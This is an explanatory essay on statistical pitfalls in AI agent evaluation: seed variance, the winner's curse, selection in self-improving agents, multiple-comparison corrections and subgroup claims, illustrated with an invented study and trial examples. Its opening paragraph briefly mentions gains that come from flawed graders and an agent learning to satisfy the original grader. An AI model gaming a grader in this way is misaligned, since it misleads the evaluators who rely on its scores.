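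The gain from the sentence usually came from flaws in the scoring. Some graders accepted a correct answer in only one format. The grader released for SpreadsheetBench did not recalculate formulas, so it treated every cell with a formula as empty. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. An agent that learned to satisfy the original grader would have shown a consistent gain with any number of seeds.

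### Five trainings, from 0% to 86%

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) reports much larger differences when training a model's weights. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct specific mistakes on copies of well-known websites. On a job-search site, the agent wrongly treated a filter for remote jobs as already switched on. The training was meant to make it click the filter, and the researchers measured how often it did so on screens from attempts kept out of training.

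The original agent chose the right click on 5% of these screens. After five separate training runs, the rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. An earlier draft of the paper had reported 0 successes in 14 across four attempts to train the agent, and concluded that training could not fix the mistake. Sahu and Pandey withdrew that claim, along with a claim that performance rose steadily with more training examples. One series had risen from 47% to 82%, but when they repeated the experiment with three different draws of training data, the averages fell from 44% to 25% and then rose to 40%.

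The five trainings averaged 53 ± 35%, a result that none of them produced. In a set of ten trainings, the results seemed to form two groups, one near 9% and the other near 80%. The evidence for two groups is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but a list of the results is clearly more informative here than a mean and standard deviation. C's results might have a similar explanation. Nine of its twelve successes on web forms came from the first seed, as one would expect if only that checkpoint had learned to fill them in.

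Sahu and Pandey also investigated the source of the variation, using three independent draws of training data and eight seeds per draw. On the remote-jobs task, the choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for at most 10%. Much of the rest could not be attributed to either. One configuration went from 5% to 86% when retrained without any changes. Training with the same seed evidently does not always give the same result, and changing only the seed may miss most of the variation. Evaluation noise was close to zero, unlike in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, probably because this test scored single actions on saved screens instead of long attempts.

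It is unclear whether such instability is typical when success starts near zero. Sahu and Pandey suggest that it arises because the agent almost never chose the right click before training, which left training very little to build on. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the original agent was even less likely to stop after completing an order on another site, yet all five training runs taught it to do so reliably, at an average rate of 97%.

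In a separate test of complete tasks on a copy of LinkedIn, a trained agent sent a connection request with a note in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 of 15 for the original agent (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.006). The researchers added attempts after the first ones looked promising, which makes the p-value somewhat too small, but a difference this large is still good evidence that the trained agent is better at this task. All 20 attempts used the same trained agent, so they do not show how often repeating the training would produce a similar improvement.

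### When three seeds are enough

Other studies have found close agreement between seeds. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the additional reward signals raised the average score by 2.6 to 3.6 points on the three benchmarks, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the ranking was the same for every seed. The t-interval for the largest gain, with four degrees of freedom, runs from about 1.1 to 6.1 points. In Yu and colleagues' study, ordinary reinforcement learning with three seeds scored 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% on tasks similar to the training tasks, and 44%, 42% and 43% on less familiar ones.

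*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for programming, reports standard deviations of about half a point for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical training runs of a coding agent differed by about two points in average score. The full training process raised the score by about 18 points, so this gain is unlikely to be due to luck in training.

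As a rough guide, three seeds per method give 80% power only if the true gain is at least about three times the standard deviation between single runs. When that standard deviation is one point, as in several of these studies, three seeds are enough to detect a gain of about three points. In the invented study, the typical standard deviation of the two methods is about 1.6 points, so three seeds are enough only for a gain of about five points, which would more than double the baseline's score. Detecting C's two-point gain would take about ten seeds per method, or more if the true standard deviation is larger.

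A gain can also remain uncertain when it appears with all three seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two starting points for reinforcement learning, and the same one scored higher with every seed. It averaged 69.58%, against 67.47% for the other, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08. The interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 3.9 points with four degrees of freedom but from −0.6 to 4.8 with two. The consistent lead makes a real gain likely, but if the two starting points were equally good, one of them would still lead with all three seeds one time in four.

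These results may not apply to agents that rarely succeed, because most of the scores were between 40% and 70%. Several studies also started every run from the same partly trained checkpoint, which hides any variation from earlier stages. Sahu and Pandey found that drawing repeated samples from one batch of training data, instead of collecting new batches, halved the standard deviation and eliminated failed training runs.

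The spread can also differ between domains. In the study by Wang and colleagues, three seeds of the Codex agent had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in medicine and 6.9 in code. A precise test on many tasks does not guarantee that training is stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found that training variance was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

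### Spending a fixed budget

Spreading a given number of evaluation runs over more checkpoints is always better, because a run on a new checkpoint reduces the error from both τ² and σ². But new checkpoints also require training. Suppose one training run takes as much compute as 20 evaluation runs. Suppose also that τ is 1.4 points and σ is 1.7, which is one plausible reading of C's results. The table shows the total compute, in units of one evaluation run, and the standard error of C's average score.

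| Checkpoints | Evaluation runs of each | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 32 | 1.5 points |
| 3 | 1 | 63 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 5 | 75 | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 1 | 126 | 0.9 points |
| 6 | 5 | 150 | 0.6 points |

Evaluating each of three checkpoints five times is about as informative as evaluating six checkpoints once, and costs much less. The best number of evaluation runs per checkpoint is

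√[(training cost / evaluation cost) × (σ² / τ²)],

which is about five here. If checkpoints really differ a great deal, τ² is large and the money is better spent on training. A single checkpoint is cheap, but a study with only one provides no estimate of τ, so the researchers could not calculate the standard error in the first row from their own data.

If more tasks are available, evaluation money is better spent on them than on repeated attempts at the same tasks, because repeated attempts don't reduce the variance that comes from which tasks are on the benchmark. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 attempts, where differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as differences between attempts. Trying 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 tasks 40 times each. But more tasks don't reduce τ² either, so a study of a training method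 still needs several checkpoints.

### Reporting one to three seeds

Many groups cannot train every method ten times. They can still report useful results if they list the score of every seed, including failed trainings, and give the baseline as many seeds as the variant. "C solved 17, 9 and 10 of 200 tasks, and the baseline solved 7, 8 and 9" takes hardly more space than a mean and standard deviation, and lets readers see how much of the gain comes from one checkpoint. The paper should also state what changed between runs, such as the data order, the data themselves or only the evaluation.

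The group should not use the best seed to represent the method. Yu and colleagues avoided this by testing the final checkpoint from every seed, without selecting any by test score. If the group wants to release C's first checkpoint because it scored highest, they should evaluate it again, since the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high.

With one seed per method and a precise enough evaluation, researchers can claim that one checkpoint beat another, but not that the training method is better. This also applies to a paper's smaller experiments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller differences in their single-seed tests of altered rewards are within seed noise. With two or three seeds, a claim about the method is reasonable if the gain is large compared with the differences between checkpoints. The group could write that C's average was higher over three trainings,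 but that most of the gain came from one checkpoint and more trainings are needed to tell whether the method helps.

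## What changes when several variants are tried?

The group with variant C also trained A, B and D, and chose C because it solved the most tasks. The highest of several scores is usually higher than that variant's true success rate, even if the group measured every score fairly. Testing several variants also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

### How well the best of twelve equal checkpoints scores

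Suppose none of the four variants had any effect, so all twelve of their checkpoints had a true success rate of 4%. On 200 independent tasks, each checkpoint would solve 8 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 2.8 tasks. Some would score above or below 8 by chance, and the group would notice the highest score.

Let F(k) be the probability that one checkpoint solves k tasks or fewer. The best of m checkpoints solves k or fewer only if all m of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵐ. The expected number of tasks that the best one solves is therefore

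E(best) = sum of [1 − F(k)ᵐ] over k = 0, 1, 2, …, 199.

For twelve checkpoints this comes to 12.8 tasks, or 6.4%. A normal approximation is simpler to calculate and gives nearly the same answer. The highest of twelve draws lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and 4% plus 1.63 × 1.39 points is 6.3%. A group whose variants had no effect could therefore expect its best checkpoint to show a relative gain of about 60%.

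| Checkpoints, all with a true rate of 4% | Expected score of the best | Apparent relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 60% |
| 50 | 7.4% | 85% |

A result chosen because it was the best tends to overstate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Even when one variant really is better, and so more likely to win, the winner's score still tends to contain more good luck than bad. The overstatement is largest when luck is large compared with the real differences between variants, as it is on a hard benchmark with few tasks.

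Choosing a variant by its total over three seeds is safer than choosing a single checkpoint. With 600 independent attempts, the standard deviation falls to 0.8 points, but the best of four variants with no real effect is still expected to score about 4.8%, a relative gain of 20%. That expected score is higher if randomness in training also makes checkpoints differ.

C's first checkpoint, which solved 17 tasks, is harder to explain this way. If all twelve checkpoints had a true success rate of 4%, the best would solve 17 or more about 4% of the time. If they all had a rate of 4.5%, the average of the four variants, this would happen about 11% of the time. So this checkpoint may really be better than the others, though probably by less than its score suggests.

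### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on data that was not used to choose it. A new run on the same 200 tasks removes the bias from lucky attempts, but those tasks may happen to suit this checkpoint, so new tasks are better. A claim about C's training method also needs new training seeds. The group should report the new results separately, because averaging them with the old ones would bring back part of the bias.

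Fresh tasks are often scarce. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests splitting the available tasks at random, scoring the candidates on one half and evaluating the choice on the other. Its method, SIREN, repeats this with ten splits and averages the results. SIREN also gives every candidate some weight, with more for those that scored higher, because a single pick can switch between candidates that are nearly tied.

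The study tested this on mathematics and law questions, with eleven models whose prompts had been tuned by one of two automatic methods. The best candidate's score on the full set of questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Much of that gap would exist without luck, because the reference value is close to the average of all the candidates, and a candidate that is really better should score above it. With the study's settings, a candidate that scored 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scored 30%. The study also includes a fairer comparison, a rule that picks one winner on half the questions and scores it on the other half. The best score on the full set was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than that rule's average result. This difference is small for a model that answers a third of the questions correctly,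 but for an agent with a success rate of 4% it would be a relative gain of about 20%.

Splitting the tasks also leaves few successes in each half when the benchmark is hard. An agent that solves 8 of 200 tasks will solve about four in each half, which is very little evidence for choosing a variant or measuring its performance.

Shrinkage needs no new data. It moves each variant's rate towards the average of all the variants, by an amount that depends on how noisy the rates are:

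adjusted rate = average + w × (observed rate − average), where w = 1 − (noise variance / observed variance).

The four variants scored 4.0%, 4.5%, 6.0% and 3.5%. Their average is 4.5% and their variance is 1.17 (in squared percentage points), while luck alone would produce a variance of 0.72 with 600 independent attempts. This makes w about 0.39 and C's adjusted rate 5.1%, which reduces its gain over the baseline from 2 points (50%) to 1.1 points (27%). Four variants are too few to estimate w well, so the 5.1% is rough, but it is probably a better forecast of C's next result than 6%.

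### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Selection misleads readers most when they cannot see that it took place. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models using people's votes for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Using data on two million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, they found that the site let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the score they liked best. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private models on the site.

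If 27 equally good models each received the same number of votes, the highest score would be expected to lie about two standard errors above their true score. Meta's models were presumably not all equally good, and the company may never have considered releasing some of them, so this only indicates how large the effect could be. On a site with many votes per model, two standard errors may be only a few points, but the top models in a ranking are often close together.

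Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to test a model privately before its release. They recommend that the site cap the number of private models, for example at three per company at a time, and stop companies from withdrawing scores. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. A cap would only reduce the winner's curse, because the best of three equally good models still scores 0.85 standard errors too high on average. The site could remove the winner's curse by publishing only votes cast after the company had chosen its model.

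### Agents that improve themselves

In agent evolution, a system tests changes that a language model proposes and starts each new round from the one with the highest score, without human involvement. Zeng and colleagues tested how well this selection works on Terminal-Bench.

The researchers first checked whether there were any good changes to find. They had a model write 100 sets of instructions for the agent, based on ten tasks, and tried each set 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The estimated success rate was 49.2% for a randomly chosen set and 61.8% for the best of the 100 on each task. Picking the highest of 100 noisy estimates would produce a rise even if all the sets were equally good (the winner's curse), so the researchers calculated how large that rise would be. The actual rise was about 3.3 points larger. Good instructions did exist, but the raw rise of 12.6 points overstated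 their benefit almost fourfold.

The usual selection methods could not identify the better sets of instructions. Zeng and colleagues tested them on another 100 sets and eleven tasks, measuring each set's quality on attempts the methods had not been given. Choosing by whether the first attempt succeeded picked the better of two sets 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Methods given two attempts were right 48.6% of the time, and language models that read the full record of an attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time. One or two attempts contain too little information for any rule to have done very well, but systems that select instructions often have to choose on this little evidence.

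Lucky scores add up over many rounds of selection. The researchers followed sixteen evolution runs, eight with each of two methods. By the end, the scores used for selection showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested every version on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

Reusing one set of tasks in every round can also let later proposals gradually adapt to the peculiarities of the test set, because they are based on earlier results (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*). Ordinary corrections for multiple tests don't cover this, because they assume that nobody used the test set to design the proposals.

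In the REUSE method, the model that proposes changes receives only the identity of the accepted change, if any, and never the scores, so the possible histories of feedback can be counted. If REUSE has accepted p changes before round t, with K candidates in each round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an accepted change. REUSE divides a total error allowance of, say, 5% among all the comparisons that any history could lead to, with the largest shares going to early rounds.

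Sun and colleagues tested rules for accepting changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and a rule accepted or rejected them using the same 2,000 examples. They used another 50,000 examples, which none of the rules could use, to check which accepted changes were real improvements.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain at the end |
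|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Separate test of each candidate at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| 5% divided equally among all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

Taking the highest score led to a false acceptance about one time in five, yet the final program was as good as the one that REUSE produced. Accepting a few useless changes may therefore do little harm if the goal is only a better program, but it would badly mislead anyone who wants to know which changes helped.

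REUSE would work poorly on a small agent benchmark. With eight candidates and a total allowance of 5%, each candidate's share in the first round is at most 0.16%. On a 200-task benchmark, even a change that lost no tasks would have to solve at least ten that the current agent fails before REUSE accepted it, and the baseline in the invented study solves only eight tasks.

### Stopping when the result looks good

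Researchers also raise the chance of a false positive when they check results repeatedly and choose which one to report. Suppose a group adds tasks in batches, calculates a p-value after each batch and stops as soon as the result is significant. If the variant makes no difference, one test at the end has a 5% chance of a false positive. With two equally spaced checks the chance is 8%, with five it is 14% and with ten it is 19%. The chance also rises when researchers save a model at several points during training and report whichever version scored highest on the benchmark.

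Medical trials offer a warning. Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, in *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, reviewed 143 trials that ended ahead of schedule because the treatment seemed to work. Half had stopped by the time 66 patients had suffered the outcome that the treatment was supposed to prevent. The median risk ratio was 0.53, which means that the typical trial appeared to cut the risk almost in half. Trials with fewer events reported much larger effects, and none with more than 195 events had a risk ratio below 0.50. (The explanation that accompanies CONSORT 2025, a set of reporting standards for trials, gives the median as 0.47. That is apparently the relative reduction, 1 − 0.53, mistaken for the risk ratio.)

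Some of these treatments may really have been very effective, since a trial of an excellent drug is more likely to end early. A later review, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit and estimation of treatment effects* (2010), compared trials that had stopped early with trials of the same questions that had not. For 39 of 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit. The exaggeration was greatest in small trials, and it appeared whether or not the researchers had followed a statistical stopping rule.

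Rules for stopping a trial early require stronger evidence at each check. Pocock's rule, for example, requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five checks, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The estimated gain can still be too large, because a trial that meets the threshold early has usually been helped by chance. For most agent studies, it is easier to fix the number of seeds and tasks in advance and look at the result once.

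### The chance of at least one false positive

If four variants make no difference and the group tests each at the 5% level, the chance of no false positives is 0.95⁴, assuming the tests are independent. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, and the family is the set of tests it covers.

Comparisons that share a baseline are correlated, because an unlucky baseline run makes all four variants look good at once. False positives therefore occur together more often, and the chance of at least one is somewhat lower than if the comparisons were independent. It is about 16% for four variants with the same number of attempts.

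Mandujano Reyes found the same pattern in a simulation of four equally good models that answered the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair of models takes six tests, and at least one test was significant in 19.2% of 2,000 simulated studies. That is almost four times the intended 5%, though less than the 26% that six independent tests would produce.

A researcher can first test whether the methods differ at all. In the invented study, a chi-square test of the five totals (24, 24, 27, 36 and 21) gives a p-value of 0.26, so the results are compatible with all five methods being equally good. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, an overall test like this had a false positive rate of 5.2%. He recommends running the overall test first and, only if it is significant, comparing individual models with a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction is still needed because the overall test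 doesn't identify which method differs.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four variants, each p-value has to be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Multiplying each p-value by four and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same result. C's p-value of 0.11 becomes 0.45. The method works however the tests depend on one another, and in the simulation it reduced the error rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

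Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the invented study the p-values are 0.11 for C, 0.65 for D, 0.67 for B and 1.00 for A. The smallest is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the researcher stops there and no result is significant.

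Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. It compares the same sorted p-values with 0.05 × 1/4, 0.05 × 2/4, 0.05 × 3/4 and 0.05. The researcher starts from the largest p-value, works down to the first one below its threshold, and declares it and all smaller ones significant. A's 1.00 is above 0.05, B's 0.67 is above 0.0375, D's 0.65 is above 0.025 and C's 0.11 is above 0.0125, so again no result is significant.

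The methods differ when several variants do well. Suppose the four p-values had been 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20.

| P-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0125, passes | 0.0125, passes | 0.0125, passes |
| 0.015 | 0.0125, fails | 0.0167, passes | 0.025, passes |
| 0.030 | 0.0125, fails | 0.025, fails | 0.0375, passes |
| 0.20 | 0.0125, fails | not tested | 0.05, fails |

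Benjamini-Hochberg finds the most improvements because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the variants declared better, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance of any false positive. If a group screens 100 variants at a 5% level and declares 20 of them better, it can expect about one of the 20 to be a false positive. That is fine for a list of ideas to try next but a poor basis for a claim about any one of them. If none of the variants works, every positive is false, and the method then limits the chance of any false positive as strictly as the others do. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every kind of dependence.

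### Using the shared baseline

Bonferroni and Holm don't account for correlation between the tests, which makes them a little stricter than necessary. Dunnett's test is designed for comparing several variants with one baseline and accounts for the correlation that the shared baseline creates. For C it gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.32 instead of 0.45. The advantage is smaller near the significance threshold. A variant in the invented study would need a gain of about 3.1 points to be significant by either method, compared with 2.5 points if it were the only variant tested.

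Since every comparison uses the baseline, it also makes sense to measure the baseline more precisely than any one variant. For a fixed total number of training runs, the best ratio of baseline seeds to seeds per variant is about the square root of the number of variants. With four variants, the baseline should get twice as many seeds as each of them.

Resampling methods estimate the correlation from the data. To apply one here, the group would shuffle its fifteen checkpoints at random among the five methods, calculate the four gains and record the largest difference from the baseline in either direction, repeating this thousands of times. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest difference is at least as big as the one observed for C. For the invented counts it is about 0.3. Because the group shuffles whole checkpoints rather than single attempts, the result also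 accounts for random variation between training runs.

Researchers need more data when they try several variants, whichever approach they choose. With a Bonferroni correction for four variants, detecting a rise from 4% to 6% with 80% power takes about 2,640 independent attempts per method instead of 1,860. If the group picks C first and then tests it alone on new data, about 1,860 attempts per method are enough for that test.

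### Corrections applied to real comparisons

When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, because another defensible analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

Comparing every pair of methods in the invented study would also produce a difference that is significant at the 0.05 level before correction. C solved 36 tasks and D solved 21, which gives a p-value of 0.04. But five methods make ten pairs, and the Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.41. A group that tested all the pairs and mentioned only this one would be reporting little more than the gap between its luckiest and unluckiest variants.

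Arawjo's evalstats applies a correction by default when a user compares several methods. It widens the confidence intervals, which are meant to hold for all the comparisons together, and groups statistically indistinguishable methods into bands. Arawjo considers Bonferroni a poor fit for such data because comparisons on the same tasks depend strongly on one another. The bands suit hard benchmarks, where a numbered ranking usually implies finer distinctions than a few dozen successes can support.

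When several variants are tested, one can easily produce a low p-value. In *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task*, Wong (2026) trained a simulated robot arm with a method that restarts practice at the point where the robot has the most trouble. To learn which details mattered, Wong tested eleven variants of the method on a drawer-opening task, with 16 seeds each. Ten did not differ significantly from ordinary training. The eleventh, which restarted more attempts at that point, was significantly worse (p = 0.044).

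If none of the eleven versions made a difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm both raise the p-value of 0.044 to 0.48. The result is not significant under Benjamini-Hochberg either, because the other ten p-values all exceeded 0.05 and the smallest would therefore have to be below 0.0045. The altered setting may well be harmful, but this experiment provides little evidence of it.

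Wong's main results hold up better. Wong compared the unaltered method with ordinary training on three tasks, and the p-values were 0.011 for lifting a cube, 0.016 for fastening a nut and 0.56 for the drawer. Holm's correction for three tests raises the first two to 0.033, which is still significant. If the eleven altered versions were counted in the same family, there would be fourteen tests, and the smallest p-value would rise to 0.15. The cube and nut data are the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on which tests are counted as one family.

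### Whether to correct at all

Some statisticians regard that as a reason not to correct. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that corrections start by assuming chance explains everything, which is strange for scientists who study nature because they expect to find regularities in it. Corrections also make researchers miss real effects. And it seems odd that the evidence for one finding should become weaker because someone also tested something else.

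Holm's method can produce especially odd results because the significance of one difference can depend on which other methods are compared. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (Ismail Fawaz, 2024) gives examples from time series classification in which the difference between two methods becomes significant when a third method is replaced. In the table of thresholds above, the variant with a p-value of 0.015 passes only because the one with 0.010 passed before it. If the group had tried a useless variant instead of the one with 0.010, 0.015 would have been the smallest p-value and would have failed against the threshold of 0.0125. A researcher could exploit this by choosing the other methods carefully.

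Rothman's argument is persuasive when readers can see and judge every comparison, but much weaker when a group tries four variants and puts the best one in the title. The other three then matter to the evidence for the best one, because the group would have written the same paper about any of them if it had scored highest.

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima recommend a multilevel model instead in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). The model estimates all the effects together and pulls them towards each other, much like the shrinkage that reduced C's rate from 6% to 5.1%. Results that are extreme mostly because of noise therefore rarely stay extreme. Bonferroni doesn't reduce the winner's curse in this way, because it leaves the estimate at 6% and only widens the interval around it. A multilevel model is attractive for a study with twenty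 variants. With four, it has little information about how much variants usually differ, so the answer depends heavily on what the researcher assumes.

Medical researchers have had the same dispute over trials that compare several treatments with one control group. James Wason and two co-authors (2014) reviewed the trials of this kind that four leading journals published in 2012 and found that 49% corrected for multiple tests. Among trials of different doses or schedules of one treatment, 67% did. A correction makes more sense in those trials, because several doses of one drug give its maker several chances to announce that the drug works. Two unrelated drugs may share a control group only to save money, and nobody would have asked for a correction if they had been tested in separate trials.

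The same reasoning can apply to agent studies. Four versions of a group's own idea are like four doses, since success with any one of them would support the idea. When an independent evaluator tests four methods from different laboratories against a common baseline, the methods are more like four drugs. Even then, a baseline that scored low by chance would make all four methods look better than they are.

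Regulators are stricter about multiple comparisons, because their decisions put drugs on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trials with multiple endpoints (2022) calls for controlling the overall false positive rate when success on any of several outcomes could support a claim that a drug works. Reporting standards let researchers decide whether to correct for multiple comparisons. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to describe any correction they made or to report that they made none.

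Much of the disagreement about correcting for multiple comparisons can be resolved by specifying what a result is for. In exploratory work, where the aim is to decide what to try next, a false lead wastes an experiment and a missed one may mean losing a good idea. It is reasonable to report uncorrected intervals for every variant, preferably with shrinkage, and Benjamini-Hochberg is useful if there are dozens of variants. A confirmatory claim, that a particular method is better and others should adopt it, needs either a comparison that the group chose before seeing any results or a correction for all the comparisons that could have led to the same claim.

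On this view, the group can say that C did best of the four variants and deserves another trial. It cannot yet say that C is better than the baseline, because even the uncorrected p-value is 0.11. To make that claim, it should train C and the baseline again with new seeds, as many as it can run, and test only that one difference.

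## When can a gain in one domain be believed?

Ten of C's twelve additional successes were in web forms, where C solved 12 of 120 and the baseline solved 2 of 120, a risk ratio of 6. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for web forms, compared with 0.11 for the whole benchmark, so the group might prefer to write about web forms instead. But four variants and five domains make 20 comparisons with the baseline, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the web-form p-value to about 0.2. In the other four domains together, C solved 24 of 480 and the baseline solved 22.

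Medical researchers face the same problem when they divide the patients in a trial by age, sex or severity of illness. If the treatment works better in one subgroup than in another, they call this a subgroup effect or an interaction. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in which 14% to 26% of trials and meta-analyses emphasised at least one possible subgroup effect in the abstract or discussion. Many such claims have turned out to be false.

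### Significant in one domain but not in another

The group can't conclude that C's training helps with web forms in particular just because its gain is significant there and not in the other domains. They would need to test whether the gains differ. Suppose a variant beats the baseline by 12 successes to 3 in one domain and by 10 to 4 in another, with 120 attempts per agent in each domain. Only the first gain is significant (p = 0.03 and 0.17), but the risk ratios, 4 and 2.5, could easily differ this much by chance (p = 0.58).

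*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much additional reasoning helped several models on the GAIA benchmark. For o1, the 95% interval for the benefit excluded zero on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. The paper concluded that reasoning effort was not effective for o1 on hard tasks. However, the interval shows only that the benefit on hard tasks was uncertain, and it might have been as large as on easy and medium tasks.

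An interaction test compares the gains directly. For risk ratios, it divides the difference between their logarithms by the standard error of that difference:

z = (ln RR₁ − ln RR₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

C's risk ratio was 6 in web forms and 24/22, or 1.09, in the other domains. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.79 and 0.09, with standard errors of 0.75 and 0.29. The difference between the logarithms is 1.70, with a standard error of 0.81, which gives a z of about 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.03. C's risk ratio was 5.5 times as high in web forms as elsewhere, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 27.

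The result depends on the scale used to measure gains. In absolute terms, C gained 8.3 points in web forms and 0.4 points elsewhere, and the p-value for the difference between these gains is about 0.02. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they look at the results.

Both p-values also fail to account for the group singling out web forms because they had the largest gain. It is fairer to test whether C's gains differ among the five domains, without singling one out. This test gives a p-value of 0.34 for risk ratios and 0.19 for absolute gains, so the data are compatible with C helping equally in every domain or not helping in any.

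The results are also compatible with large differences between domains that the study was too small to detect. In spreadsheets, each method solved 5 of 120, but the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.3 to 3.4. Interaction tests need a lot of data. If a benchmark has two equal halves, the gain in each half has a standard error √2 times that of the overall gain, and the difference between the two gains has a standard error twice that of the overall gain. Detecting a difference between the two gains that is as large as the overall gain therefore takes four times as many attempts as detecting the overall gain.

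### Aspirin and star signs

A well-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2 (1988), a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin reduced deaths from heart attacks and other vascular causes by 23% over five weeks. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% among patients born under Gemini or Libra and to reduce them by 28% among everyone else.

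An interaction test would not have shown that this result was luck. The two estimates had standard errors of 13 and 5 percentage points, so the difference of 37 points has a standard error of about 14 and a p-value of about 0.008. But twelve star signs form 66 pairs, any of which could have stood out, and a Bonferroni correction for 66 tests raises the p-value to about 0.5. C's advantage in web forms, with an interaction p-value of 0.03, is weaker statistical evidence than the difference between star signs. It is more plausible only because a training method might help with one kind of task.

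Plausible subgroup findings have misled doctors. The first large trial of aspirin for patients with temporary, stroke-like attacks found that it prevented strokes in men but not in women. Many physicians withheld aspirin from women for years, until later studies failed to confirm the difference. In a trial of surgery on the neck arteries, researchers checked more than 20 patient characteristics and concluded that the operation was less beneficial for patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial that assigned the dose at random had results in the opposite direction.

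*Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 117 subgroup claims from 64 trials. Only 46 had a significant interaction test. Other researchers had tried to confirm just five of those 46, and none found a significant subgroup effect. Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, since even with a true rate of 45%, all five would fail about 5% of the time. Some of the later studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

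### The ICEMAN criteria applied to web forms

Schandelmaier and colleagues developed ICEMAN, a questionnaire for judging subgroup claims, because most claims will never undergo such a check. They collected 36 criteria from the literature, cut them to a short list with a panel of experts, and tested drafts with 17 researchers and journal editors. The version for single trials has five questions, each with four possible answers, and the manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020), explains how to choose between them. The answers for C's gain in web forms are as follows.

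| Question | Answer for C | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | No, they noticed web forms in the results | Definitely reduced |
| Does earlier evidence support the effect? | There is none | Probably reduced |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | p is about 0.03; ICEMAN treats anything from 0.01 to 0.05 as weak | Probably reduced |
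| Did they test only a few possible effects, or allow for the number? | 20 comparisons without a correction | Definitely reduced |
| If the subgroups divide up a continuous scale, did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Domains are not a scale | Does not apply |

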